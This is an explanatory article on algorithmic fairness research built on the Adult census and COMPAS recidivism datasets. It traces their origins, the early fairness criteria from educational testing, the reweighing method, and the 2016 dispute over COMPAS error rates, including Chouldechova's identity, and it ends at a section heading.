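# What Research on the COMPAS and Adult Datasets Established Despite Their Flaws

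## What the Adult and COMPAS data are and how they became standard

Fair machine learning, also called algorithmic fairness, is a field of computer science that studies how automated predictions about people differ between groups such as races or sexes, and how to measure and reduce those differences. These predictions help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. For most of the field's history, researchers have tested their ideas on a few small public datasets, most often Adult and COMPAS. Adult contains data on American incomes from a 1994 census survey. The COMPAS data combine court and jail records from Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

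Both datasets have serious defects. For example, Adult uses an arbitrary income threshold, and the COMPAS data uses arrests as a proxy for offences. Hundreds of papers therefore rely at least partly on data that a careful researcher would not choose today. Other fields, including AI safety research, also rely on convenient shared testbeds, which are datasets or environments that many researchers use to develop and compare methods. How much of the work on Adult and COMPAS remains valid therefore matters to those fields too.

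### Adult: a census file for testing classifiers

Adult was first used in research unrelated to fairness. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated it to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, in April 1996 (*Adult*, 1996). Kohavi's *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996) used it that year to compare classifiers. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past examples, that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "disapprove". Kohavi asked whether naive Bayes, a very simple kind of classifier, keeps up with decision trees as the amount of data grows. He thought it often did not, and proposed a hybrid of the two.

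He tried the hybrid on 29 files, including ones about irises, mushrooms and chess positions. Adult was attractive because it was large, one of only three files with more than 10,000 rows. He described it only in a footnote. On Adult, the hybrid classified 85.9 percent of cases correctly, against 84.5 percent for the decision tree and 83.9 percent for naive Bayes, according to Kohavi and Becker's codebook for the file. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody would get about 75 percent right, so the methods had a fairly narrow range in which to differ.

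The documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", without specifying the survey. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to a yearly supplement of the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment figures. Becker had kept people older than 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had more than $100 of income. That left 48,842 people, each described by 14 attributes.

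An invented but typical row would read: 37 years old, works for a private employer, finished high school, divorced, repairs machinery, white, male, no capital gains or losses, 40 hours a week, born in the United States. The row ends with the label to predict, which is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. The label is "no" for this man and "yes" for about 24 percent of the people in the file. Of all the people in the file, two thirds are men, 85.5 percent are white and 9.6 percent are Black.

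### The COMPAS data: records assembled for a newspaper-style investigation

The second dataset began with ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation that wanted to find out whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, was made by Northpointe, now Equivant. Defendants booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into several scores, including one for the risk of recidivism, or committing a new crime. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

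ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built the dataset. They chose Broward County because it was large, used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and was in a state with strong open-records laws. Through a records request to the sheriff's office, they obtained scores for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth to find out who had a further offense on record by April 2016.

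Following Northpointe's practice, ProPublica defined recidivism as a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking within two years of the scoring. This excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The best-known file from this work has 7,214 rows, one for each defendant with two years of follow-up, and about 45 percent of these defendants had a new arrest. Many later papers use a version with 6,172 rows, from which ProPublica's code removes defendants whose records do not match up well, for example because the arrest and the scoring were more than 30 days apart.

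*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news story, opens with two cases that illustrate what a row of the COMPAS data describes. An 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours was arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. She scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery was arrested for shoplifting. He scored 3 and went on to commit a grand theft. The reporters chose these cases to make a point, so they are not a representative sample, but their details match the columns that researchers use: age, sex, race, counts of earlier offences, the current charge, the score and the outcome.

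Researchers use the COMPAS data in two ways. Some audit COMPAS itself by comparing its scores with what happened afterwards, as ProPublica did. Others ignore the scores and train a new classifier to predict re-arrest from age, charge and criminal history. Most papers that propose new methods take the second approach, so their "results on COMPAS" provide no information about the commercial product.

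### How often researchers used them, and why

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) made the most careful count of the datasets used in fairness research, in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. They found 558 articles on fairness in the proceedings of seven major conferences and a number of workshops from 2014 to June 2021. These articles used more than 200 datasets, over 100 of them only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles and the COMPAS data in 81. German Credit, a set of 1,000 bank loans from the 1970s, was third with 35.

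The concentration is much heavier in research on bias-reduction methods, which are procedures applied before, during or after training to shrink a measured gap between groups. Hort and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 324 experimental publications on these methods. Of these, 77 percent used Adult and 51 percent used the COMPAS data, and the average publication tested its method on 2.7 datasets. Claims about which method works best therefore depend on Adult more than anything else in the field does. Fabris and colleagues found less concentration mostly because they also counted work on images, language and search rankings.

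Newer surveys suggest that researchers still commonly use both datasets. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers systems that learn from data spread over many devices or institutions, and reports that 33 of 48 works used Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult and 30 of the COMPAS data.

Both datasets became standard partly for practical reasons. They are free to download, and Adult's two data files total less than 6 megabytes, so a student can run hundreds of experiments on a laptop. Both also record race and sex, which a fairness experiment needs and which many organisations cannot or will not release. Calders and colleagues chose Adult partly for that reason in their 2009 paper, the earliest fairness study on Adult that Ding and colleagues could find.

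Adult's popularity then led more researchers to use it. A widely cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues used Adult, and its method became a standard baseline for later ones. Software packages such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn then included Adult as a ready-made example. In 2021, Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that used it. Researchers who wanted to compare a new method with earlier ones had to run it on the same data. Hort and colleagues still advise authors to include at least Adult and COMPAS for such comparisons, while noting the criticism of both.

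*Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of their survey, lists the most used datasets for each research problem. Adult comes first for classification, and also for clustering, anomaly detection and data summarisation. These problems have little in common except that they all need a table of people with a sex or race column.

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 publications. They argue that the most easily obtained attributes influence what researchers study. None of the 36 datasets they looked at recorded religion, although anti-discrimination law around the world protects it. Three recorded something about disability or health, but none of the publications used it.

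### The basic vocabulary, with an invented example

Most of the field's results concern a few simple ratios. Suppose a tool estimates each person's probability of re-arrest and, for simplicity, gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.6. A cutoff turns the score into a decision. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tool flags everyone who scores 0.6 and nobody who scores 0.1. (For COMPAS, ProPublica put the cutoff between 4 and 5, so medium and high scores both counted as flagged.) The table below uses invented numbers to show how this might turn out for two groups of 100 people.

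| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, re-arrested (true positives) | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested (false positives) | 24 | 8 |
| Not flagged, re-arrested (false negatives) | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged, not re-arrested (true negatives) | 36 | 72 |
| Base rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 = 10% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
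| Positive predictive value | 36 of 60 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

The four counts at the top of each column form the group's confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the tool predicted and what then happened. Every figure below them is calculated from these counts by division, and the important detail is the denominator.

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the whole group that has the outcome.
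- The false positive rate looks only at people without the outcome and gives the share of them whom the tool flagged anyway.
- The false negative rate looks only at people with the outcome and gives the share whom the tool missed.
- Positive predictive value starts from the flagged people and gives the share who turned out to have the outcome.

Calibration is a property of the score before anyone applies a cutoff. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive the score z, a share z has the outcome. The invented score is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 percent of people who score 0.6 are re-arrested, as are 10 percent of those who score 0.1 (4 of 40 in group A, 8 of 80 in group B). COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so researchers usually check whether people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate regardless of group.

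Each ratio can be the basis of a fairness standard. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive value across groups, and the example meets it. Error rate balance, also called equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The example fails this standard because innocent members of group A are flagged at four times the rate of innocent members of group B. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires the tool to flag equal shares of each group. The example fails this standard too, with 60 people flagged in one group and 20 in the other.

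### Proofs, definitions and measurements

Papers that use the Adult or COMPAS data report very different kinds of results, and a fault in the data undermines some of these results more than others.

Some of the results are proofs. The table above contains a small one, showing that a score can be calibrated in both groups and still produce very unequal error rates. Anyone can check this by hand, and mistakes in Broward County's records could not undo it because it does not use them. Data matter only when someone applies a proof to a particular place, since its assumptions have to hold there. For example, a theorem about groups with different base rates does not apply where the base rates are the same.

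Definitions and classifications are not true or false in the way factual claims are. Error rate balance is a precise way to state a complaint, and its value depends on whether it captures something people care about and distinguishes things that are easily confused. A dataset can prompt a good definition even if its numbers are wrong. It can also limit what researchers consider, as the absence of religion from the standard datasets suggests.

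A measurement is a statement about what happened when someone ran a procedure on particular data. Examples include Kohavi's finding that his hybrid beat naive Bayes by two percentage points on Adult, and any report that a bias-reduction method halved the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants but reduced accuracy. A measurement can be correct for one dataset and still lack external validity, meaning that it doesn't hold elsewhere. Defects in the data do harm by making this more likely.

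A reasonable defence of the two datasets is that, despite their flaws, sharing them helped researchers develop methods. Fabris and colleagues, who are critical of both, provide part of this defence. The data come from real human processes, record protected attributes and have base rates that differ between groups, so they pose the problem that the methods are meant to solve. Using them also signals that "the data was not made up to fit the algorithm". Shared data also make it possible to compare methods. If two teams each test on private data, nobody can tell whether the better result came from the better method. On this view, Adult need not resemble the data of any bank or court, as long as it allows a fair comparison between methods.

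The same authors warn against sweeping claims about the real world based on these datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that tests on such a narrow selection of datasets may reflect quirks of the data and its processing more than the quality of a method. The defence of using these datasets is unnecessary for proofs and fairly easy to accept for definitions, so the main disagreement is about comparisons between methods. If the methods that do best on Adult also tend to do best on other data, Adult was a useful benchmark despite its faults. If the ranking changes from one dataset to the next, much of what those papers measured was specific to Adult.

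## Before 2016: fairness in educational testing and the first experiments on Adult

By 1976, psychologists who studied school and job tests had defined most of the fairness criteria that computer scientists use today, and had shown that several of them conflict. Adult appeared in 1996 and the COMPAS data in 2016. The computer scientists who took up fairness around 2009 mostly worked on a different problem, how to change a classifier's predictions, and they needed data like Adult to do it.

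### How psychologists defined a fair test

The American debate over tests followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money. Both relied on standardised tests, and critics asked whether the tests were discriminatory too. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed and translates it into the terms of machine learning. A standardised test works much like a classifier. It turns answers into a score, a college or employer chooses a cutoff, and later grades or job performance show who succeeded. The main difference from COMPAS is that a high test score helps the person who gets it.

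Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a group if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for the group's members. Suppose a college used one formula to predict every student's grades from the SAT, the common American admission test. If Black students regularly earned better grades than the formula predicted, the test would be biased against them.

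Cleary checked this at three racially integrated colleges. At two in the east, the relationship between scores and grades did not differ significantly between Black and white students. At one in the southwest, the formula predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. The data were far from clean, since Cleary identified students' race from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell. The definition nevertheless became a professional standard in testing.

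In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test can meet Cleary's standard and still have very different false positive and false negative rates in groups with different base rates. He wanted the share of each group selected to be proportional to the share that could do the job. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another could do it, their selection rates should also be in the ratio 50 to 80.

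A year later, in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Cole argued that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Robert Linn described equal positive predictive value in 1973 without recommending it, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added error rate balance in 1976.

The table below gives these criteria in modern notation. A is a person's group, R is the score, Y = 1 means the person succeeds or would succeed, and D = 1 means the institution selects the person. The middle column shows what must be equal across groups.

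| Proposed by | Must be equal across groups | Closest modern term |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, 1966 | E(Y ∣ R = r, A = a) at every score r | Calibration within groups |
| Thorndike, 1971 | P(D = 1 ∣ A = a) ÷ P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) | None |
| Cole, 1972 | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A = a) | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) and P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) | Error rate balance |

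Cole's report supports Hutchinson and Mitchell's reading, although translations like these can make old work look more modern than it was. Among people whose later performance is above the pass mark, Cole's formula compares two groups' probabilities of scoring above the cutoff. Cole called this the "equal opportunity model", and computer scientists introduced the same criterion in 2016 as "equality of opportunity".

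### Which conflicts they had already derived

Cole also used invented numbers to show how far the criteria diverge. In one example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31 percent of the minority applicants and 50 percent of the majority applicants would succeed if admitted, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups. Each criterion requires a different set of cutoffs.

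| Criterion | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Statistical parity | 20% | 20% |

Under Cleary's criterion, at most 4 or 5 of the roughly 31 minority applicants who would have succeeded get a place. Under Cole's criterion, 32 percent of the applicants who would have succeeded get a place in each group. Cole also examined five cases in which an institution switches from its most selective rule to equal opportunity. The two largest drops in the share of selected people who succeed were from 88 to 81 percent and from 81 to 75 percent. Papers on bias-reduction methods still report this kind of trade-off.

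Richard Darlington had already explained the conflict with algebra in 1971. He restated the criteria as correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Write ρ(A,Y) for the correlation between group and success, ρ(R,Y) for the correlation between score and success, and ρ(A,R) for the correlation between group and score. Darlington's four versions of a fair test are:

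- ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y), which corresponds to Cleary's criterion
- ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which corresponds to Thorndike's
- ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), which Cole's model satisfies
- ρ(A,R) = 0, which is close to statistical parity

Suppose the correlation between group and success, ρ(A,Y), is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and success, ρ(R,Y), is 0.5. The four versions then require correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A test has only one such correlation, so it can satisfy only one version. The first three agree if the test predicts perfectly, with ρ(R,Y) = 1, or if group and success are uncorrelated, with ρ(A,Y) = 0. The impossibility theorem of 2016 has the same two exceptions. Darlington's result is narrower because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, correlations fully capture these criteria only when the quantities follow a normal distribution.

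Petersen and Novick compared a larger set of criteria in 1976 and found more conflicts. However, they rejected error rate balance partly because they mistakenly thought it required equal base rates, an error that Hutchinson and Mitchell note. Suppose a test selects 80 percent of the people who would succeed and 20 percent of those who would not, in both groups. The error rates are then equal whatever the base rates are. If 30 of 100 people in one group would succeed, the test selects 24 of them and 14 others, so 63 percent of those selected succeed. If 50 of 100 in the other group would succeed, it selects 40 of them and 10 others, so 80 percent of those selected succeed. The test therefore satisfies error rate balance despite the unequal base rates, but it does not satisfy predictive parity.

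Psychologists continued to work on the problem. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) considered a test that is unbiased in the strong sense that people with the same ability have the same chance of every score, whatever their group. Assuming normally distributed abilities and a single cutoff, they proved that if two groups have the same spread of ability but different averages, the group with the higher average has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

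The reason is that most mistakes happen near the cutoff. In an example they give, everyone is able enough to deserve selection, and the test wrongly rejects 16 percent of people just above the cutoff but only 2 percent of those far above it. If 80 percent of one group is just above the cutoff and 80 percent of the other is far above it, the test wrongly rejects about 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, even though it treats equally able people alike. With risk of re-arrest in place of ability, the theorem predicts the pattern that ProPublica reported for COMPAS eight years later.

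### Why the debate stopped

Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely ended after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Cole's 2001 verdict that the results "were ultimately disappointing", because no generally accepted way of deciding whether a test is fair had emerged. Several participants had concluded that the criteria expressed different values, such as rewarding individual merit or giving each group its share, and that no one could choose between them on statistical grounds. Test makers turned to the more tractable question of whether people of equal ability but from different groups do equally well on a particular test item, a check they still use.

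One criterion, statistical parity, reached policy in 1981, when the US Employment Service began to rank job applicants only against members of their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. Employers who applied a single cutoff to those ranks would select equal shares of each group, as the criterion requires. Congress banned race-norming in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

Educational testing kept Cleary's approach. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), one of the papers that established the later theorem, describes calibration as a widely accepted standard in that field. Research on COMPAS therefore cannot be credited with the main fairness criteria or with discovering that they conflict, though computer scientists had largely overlooked the older work.

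### Reweighing, worked through on Adult

The first computer scientists to study fairness wanted to train a classifier on records of past discrimination without reproducing that discrimination. Their example was an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. A classifier trained on those records would learn the same preference.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed several ways to alter the training data first. The best known is reweighing, which leaves every record unchanged but makes some count for more than others. The weight of a record is

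P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label).

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common the combination would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

Kamiran and Calders count 16,192 women and 32,650 men in Adult, and the share earning more than $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among the men. About 24 percent of all the people in the file earn that much, which implies 1,770 women and 9,920 men. If sex and income were unrelated, 24 percent of the women, or 3,870, would earn that much (these counts are rounded to the nearest ten). Each high-earning woman therefore counts as 3,870/1,770, or 2.19, people during training. The other weights are calculated the same way.

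| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 1,770 | 3,870 | 2.19 |
| Women, low income | 14,420 | 12,320 | 0.85 |
| Men, high income | 9,920 | 7,810 | 0.79 |
| Men, low income | 22,730 | 24,840 | 1.09 |

The learning method then uses these weights wherever it would otherwise count records. In the weighted file, 24 percent of both women and men have a high income. The formula reduces the gap between them to zero in any file.

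A classifier trained without the sex column can still treat women and men differently, because other columns, such as occupation, marital status and hours worked, carry information about sex. Kamiran and Calders tested the effect of deleting the column by training an ordinary decision tree. On Adult, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income was 16.48 points with the column and 16.65 points without it. Deleting the protected attribute nearly halved the gap in a Dutch census file, from 34.91 to 17.92 points, and barely changed it in a file on crime in American communities. These results show that how much deletion helps depends on the data, and that it does not always remove the gap.

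Their own methods did much better on Adult. With a decision tree, for example, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. This method is related to reweighing, but it duplicates or drops records near the boundary between the two predictions. Reweighing kept accuracy high but generally offered a worse balance between accuracy and the gap. In all these tests, the researchers altered only the training records and measured the results on untouched ones.

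The same paper also proves a result about how much accuracy is lost by closing the gap. A classifier that predicted every income in Adult correctly would select men at a rate 19.45 percentage points higher than women, matching the gap in the labels. Selecting equal shares of men and women without changing the total would mean switching about 2,100 women from low to high and about 2,100 men from high to low. All 4,200 of these predictions would be wrong, so accuracy would fall by 8.6 points. Real classifiers lose less because their predictions for many people are uncertain, and some of the predictions that change were already wrong.

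### What the other early papers did, and what Adult could show

Three other teams also used Adult to show how much accuracy remained as the gap between groups shrank. In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer compared three modified versions of naive Bayes, including one that trains separate models for men and women. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues converted each record into a new representation meant to hide the person's group while keeping what is useful for prediction. In 2015 Feldman and colleagues adjusted the data's columns until their distributions matched across groups.

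In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the most influential new definition of the period and one that needed no dataset. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, a distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and in a yes-or-no decision their chances of a "yes" may differ by no more than d(x, y). If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, a bank that approves one with probability 0.7 must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The hard part is agreeing on the distance, which data about incomes cannot settle. This idea also had a forerunner in the testing debate. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired, which Hutchinson and Mitchell treat as a special case of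 individual fairness.

Up to 2015, Adult therefore contributed mostly to the development of methods. Experiments on it showed that the methods ran on a real dataset of reasonable size, and that balancing the training data also shrank the gap in predictions for people the classifier had not seen. The second result was worth testing because the reweighing formula doesn't guarantee it. Kamiran and Calders also found large reductions with little loss of accuracy on the Dutch census and the crime data, so the result is probably not peculiar to Adult. It is harder to establish whether one method reliably beats another, and researchers compared them systematically only later.

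These experiments are much weaker evidence that the methods reduce discrimination. Kamiran and Calders define discrimination as the difference between the shares of men and women who get the favourable prediction, which is a failure of statistical parity. Adult's label records what people earned, and nobody in the file was applying for anything, so predicting a high income for more women doesn't raise anyone's pay. The gap between men and women may reflect unequal pay for the same work, but also differences in hours, occupation and age, and the method removes the whole gap without distinguishing between these causes.

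Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the recorded labels while supposing that those labels might come from a biased process, and they conceded that insisting on high accuracy is then debatable. If a bureau's records wrongly mark a qualified woman as unsuitable, a classifier that corrects the mistake loses accuracy, just as it would by recommending someone who can't do the job. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need independent evidence of who was qualified, which Adult doesn't contain.

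## 2016: the dispute over COMPAS scores and the arithmetic behind it

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both sides worked from the same Broward County records, and each could support its main claim with them. Within months, several researchers explained how this was possible, using a short piece of algebra that does not depend on the records.

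### What ProPublica counted

The reporters treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest. Their file of 7,214 defendants includes 3,696 Black and 2,454 white people. ProPublica published four counts for each group, and the percentages below are calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
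| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica's main finding was a gap in false positive rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Nearly half of the white defendants who were arrested again had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants who were.

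The gap also appeared when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high. At that stricter cutoff, the false positive rates were 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. For a separate COMPAS score that predicts violent crime, the rates were 38 and 18 percent. The reporters also used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of an outcome. They found that among defendants with the same age group, sex, criminal history, type of charge and re-arrest outcome, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

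### The exchange between Northpointe and ProPublica

Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table, which shows that 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants rated higher-risk were arrested again. A judge can therefore read the rating in nearly the same way for both groups. The company, now called Equivant, maintains on its web page *Response to ProPublica* that the claim of bias fails once the correct statistics replace ProPublica's. It preferred the share of higher-risk defendants who were not arrested again, which is 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants. It called the gap in false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

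ProPublica replied that a judge who knows the score wants to know whether the person will reoffend, but a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. The reporters added that COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, while only 51 percent had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. Thorndike's 1971 criterion makes the same comparison between the share selected and the base rate.

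ProPublica's reply confused the two denominators. It described the 45 and 23 percent as the shares of higher-risk Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified, but they are the shares of Black and white defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher-risk. Among higher-risk defendants, the misclassified shares are the 37 and 41 percent that Northpointe preferred, with the higher share for white defendants.

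Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered with likelihood ratios, which measure how much a rating changes the odds of re-arrest. The ratio is the share of people with a new arrest who were flagged, divided by the share of people without one who were flagged. It is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so the rating is more informative about white defendants.

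In ProPublica's own counts, a Black defendant with a higher-risk rating is more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with one, the opposite of what ProPublica concluded. The rating raises a white defendant's odds of a new arrest from 0.65 to 1.45, and a Black defendant's by a smaller factor, from 1.06 to 1.70.

### The objections of Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published the most detailed independent criticism, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They worried that a faulty study would turn policymakers against statistical tools, which they believed predict better than unaided professional judgement and could help reduce imprisonment.

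One of their objections is that ProPublica tested the tool on the wrong people. Northpointe developed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole, while everyone in ProPublica's sample was awaiting trial. This is a fair point about the tool's design, but Broward County used the scores on people awaiting trial, so errors in that group mattered.

They also objected that ProPublica had merged two of COMPAS's three risk categories. They recommended calculating error rates both with medium and high scores combined and with high scores alone, and did so for 5,278 defendants. With the categories combined, the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. With high scores alone, they were 14 and 5 percent. The stricter cutoff lowers both rates but raises the ratio between them from about two to about three, so using it does not remove the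 disparity.

Flores and colleagues' criticism of a weaker ProPublica result is more persuasive. The reporters tested whether the difference in re-arrest between high and low scorers was smaller for Black defendants, and got a p-value of 0.0574. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. ProPublica still concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues argued that a sample of more than 10,000 people calls for a much stricter standard, because even trivial differences can pass the usual one.

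Their main argument was that psychologists already had a professional standard for test bias, and that ProPublica had not applied it. Under this standard, which descends from Cleary's 1966 definition, a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same outcome in every group. In a model that adjusted for age and sex but not the score, Black defendants had 45 percent higher odds of a new arrest than white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score reduced the difference to 9 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one about 70 percent of the time, whether both were Black or both were white.

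Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias, but their test doesn't support a conclusion that broad. They compare the outcomes of people with the same score, while ProPublica's regression compares the scores of people with the same outcome. COMPAS does well on the first comparison and badly on the second, and neither result refutes the other.

### Chouldechova's identity

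Chouldechova worked out exactly how the two comparisons are connected. For a group of N people with base rate p, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The derivation takes three steps.

1. The group contains pN people with a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. The number of true positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR).
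2. Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N people without a new arrest. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit the formula, as any set of counts must.

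| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If a tool has the same positive predictive value in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, and also the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. The false positive rates must then differ by the ratio of the first factors, 1.059/0.649, or 1.63. A tool with equal predictive values therefore cannot also have equal error rates unless the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. (The formula is also not useful for a tool that flags nobody who will be re-arrested.) In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem about the scores themselves.

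Rearranging the formula shows that a group's likelihood ratio equals the odds of re-arrest among its flagged members divided by the odds in the whole group. If flagged people have the same odds in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio. Base rates therefore also affected the likelihood ratios that ProPublica cited in answer to the base-rate objection.

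Chouldechova started from the dispute and plotted the COMPAS scores' error rates at every possible cutoff. The gap between Black and white defendants persisted throughout. She explained this gap with an identity that holds for any data because it follows from the definitions of the four rates alone. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a 2019 audit, found a processing error in ProPublica's file that affects the counts, but the corrected counts also satisfy the identity.

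<br>

The reporters accepted the explanation, writing in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that the disparity "arises inevitably from the test's design".

### What it would cost to equalise the errors

A tool's designers cannot change the base rates, but under the identity they can choose which of the other three quantities will differ between groups. Chouldechova considered a case in which Black defendants have the same positive predictive value as white defendants, 0.591, and the same false positive rate. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise to about 0.7.

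In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS would then give a low score to about 1,290 of the 1,901 Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 532. The number of Black defendants wrongly rated as higher risk would fall from 805 to about 420. COMPAS would treat defendants who were not rearrested more equally, but mostly by giving low scores to far more of those who were.

Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to let the positive predictive values differ, for example by setting a higher cutoff for one group. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, about 70 percent of flagged Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 59 percent of flagged white defendants. A higher-risk rating would then correspond to a different likelihood of rearrest depending on the defendant's race, which both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues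 considered unfair.

### From unequal errors to unequal penalties

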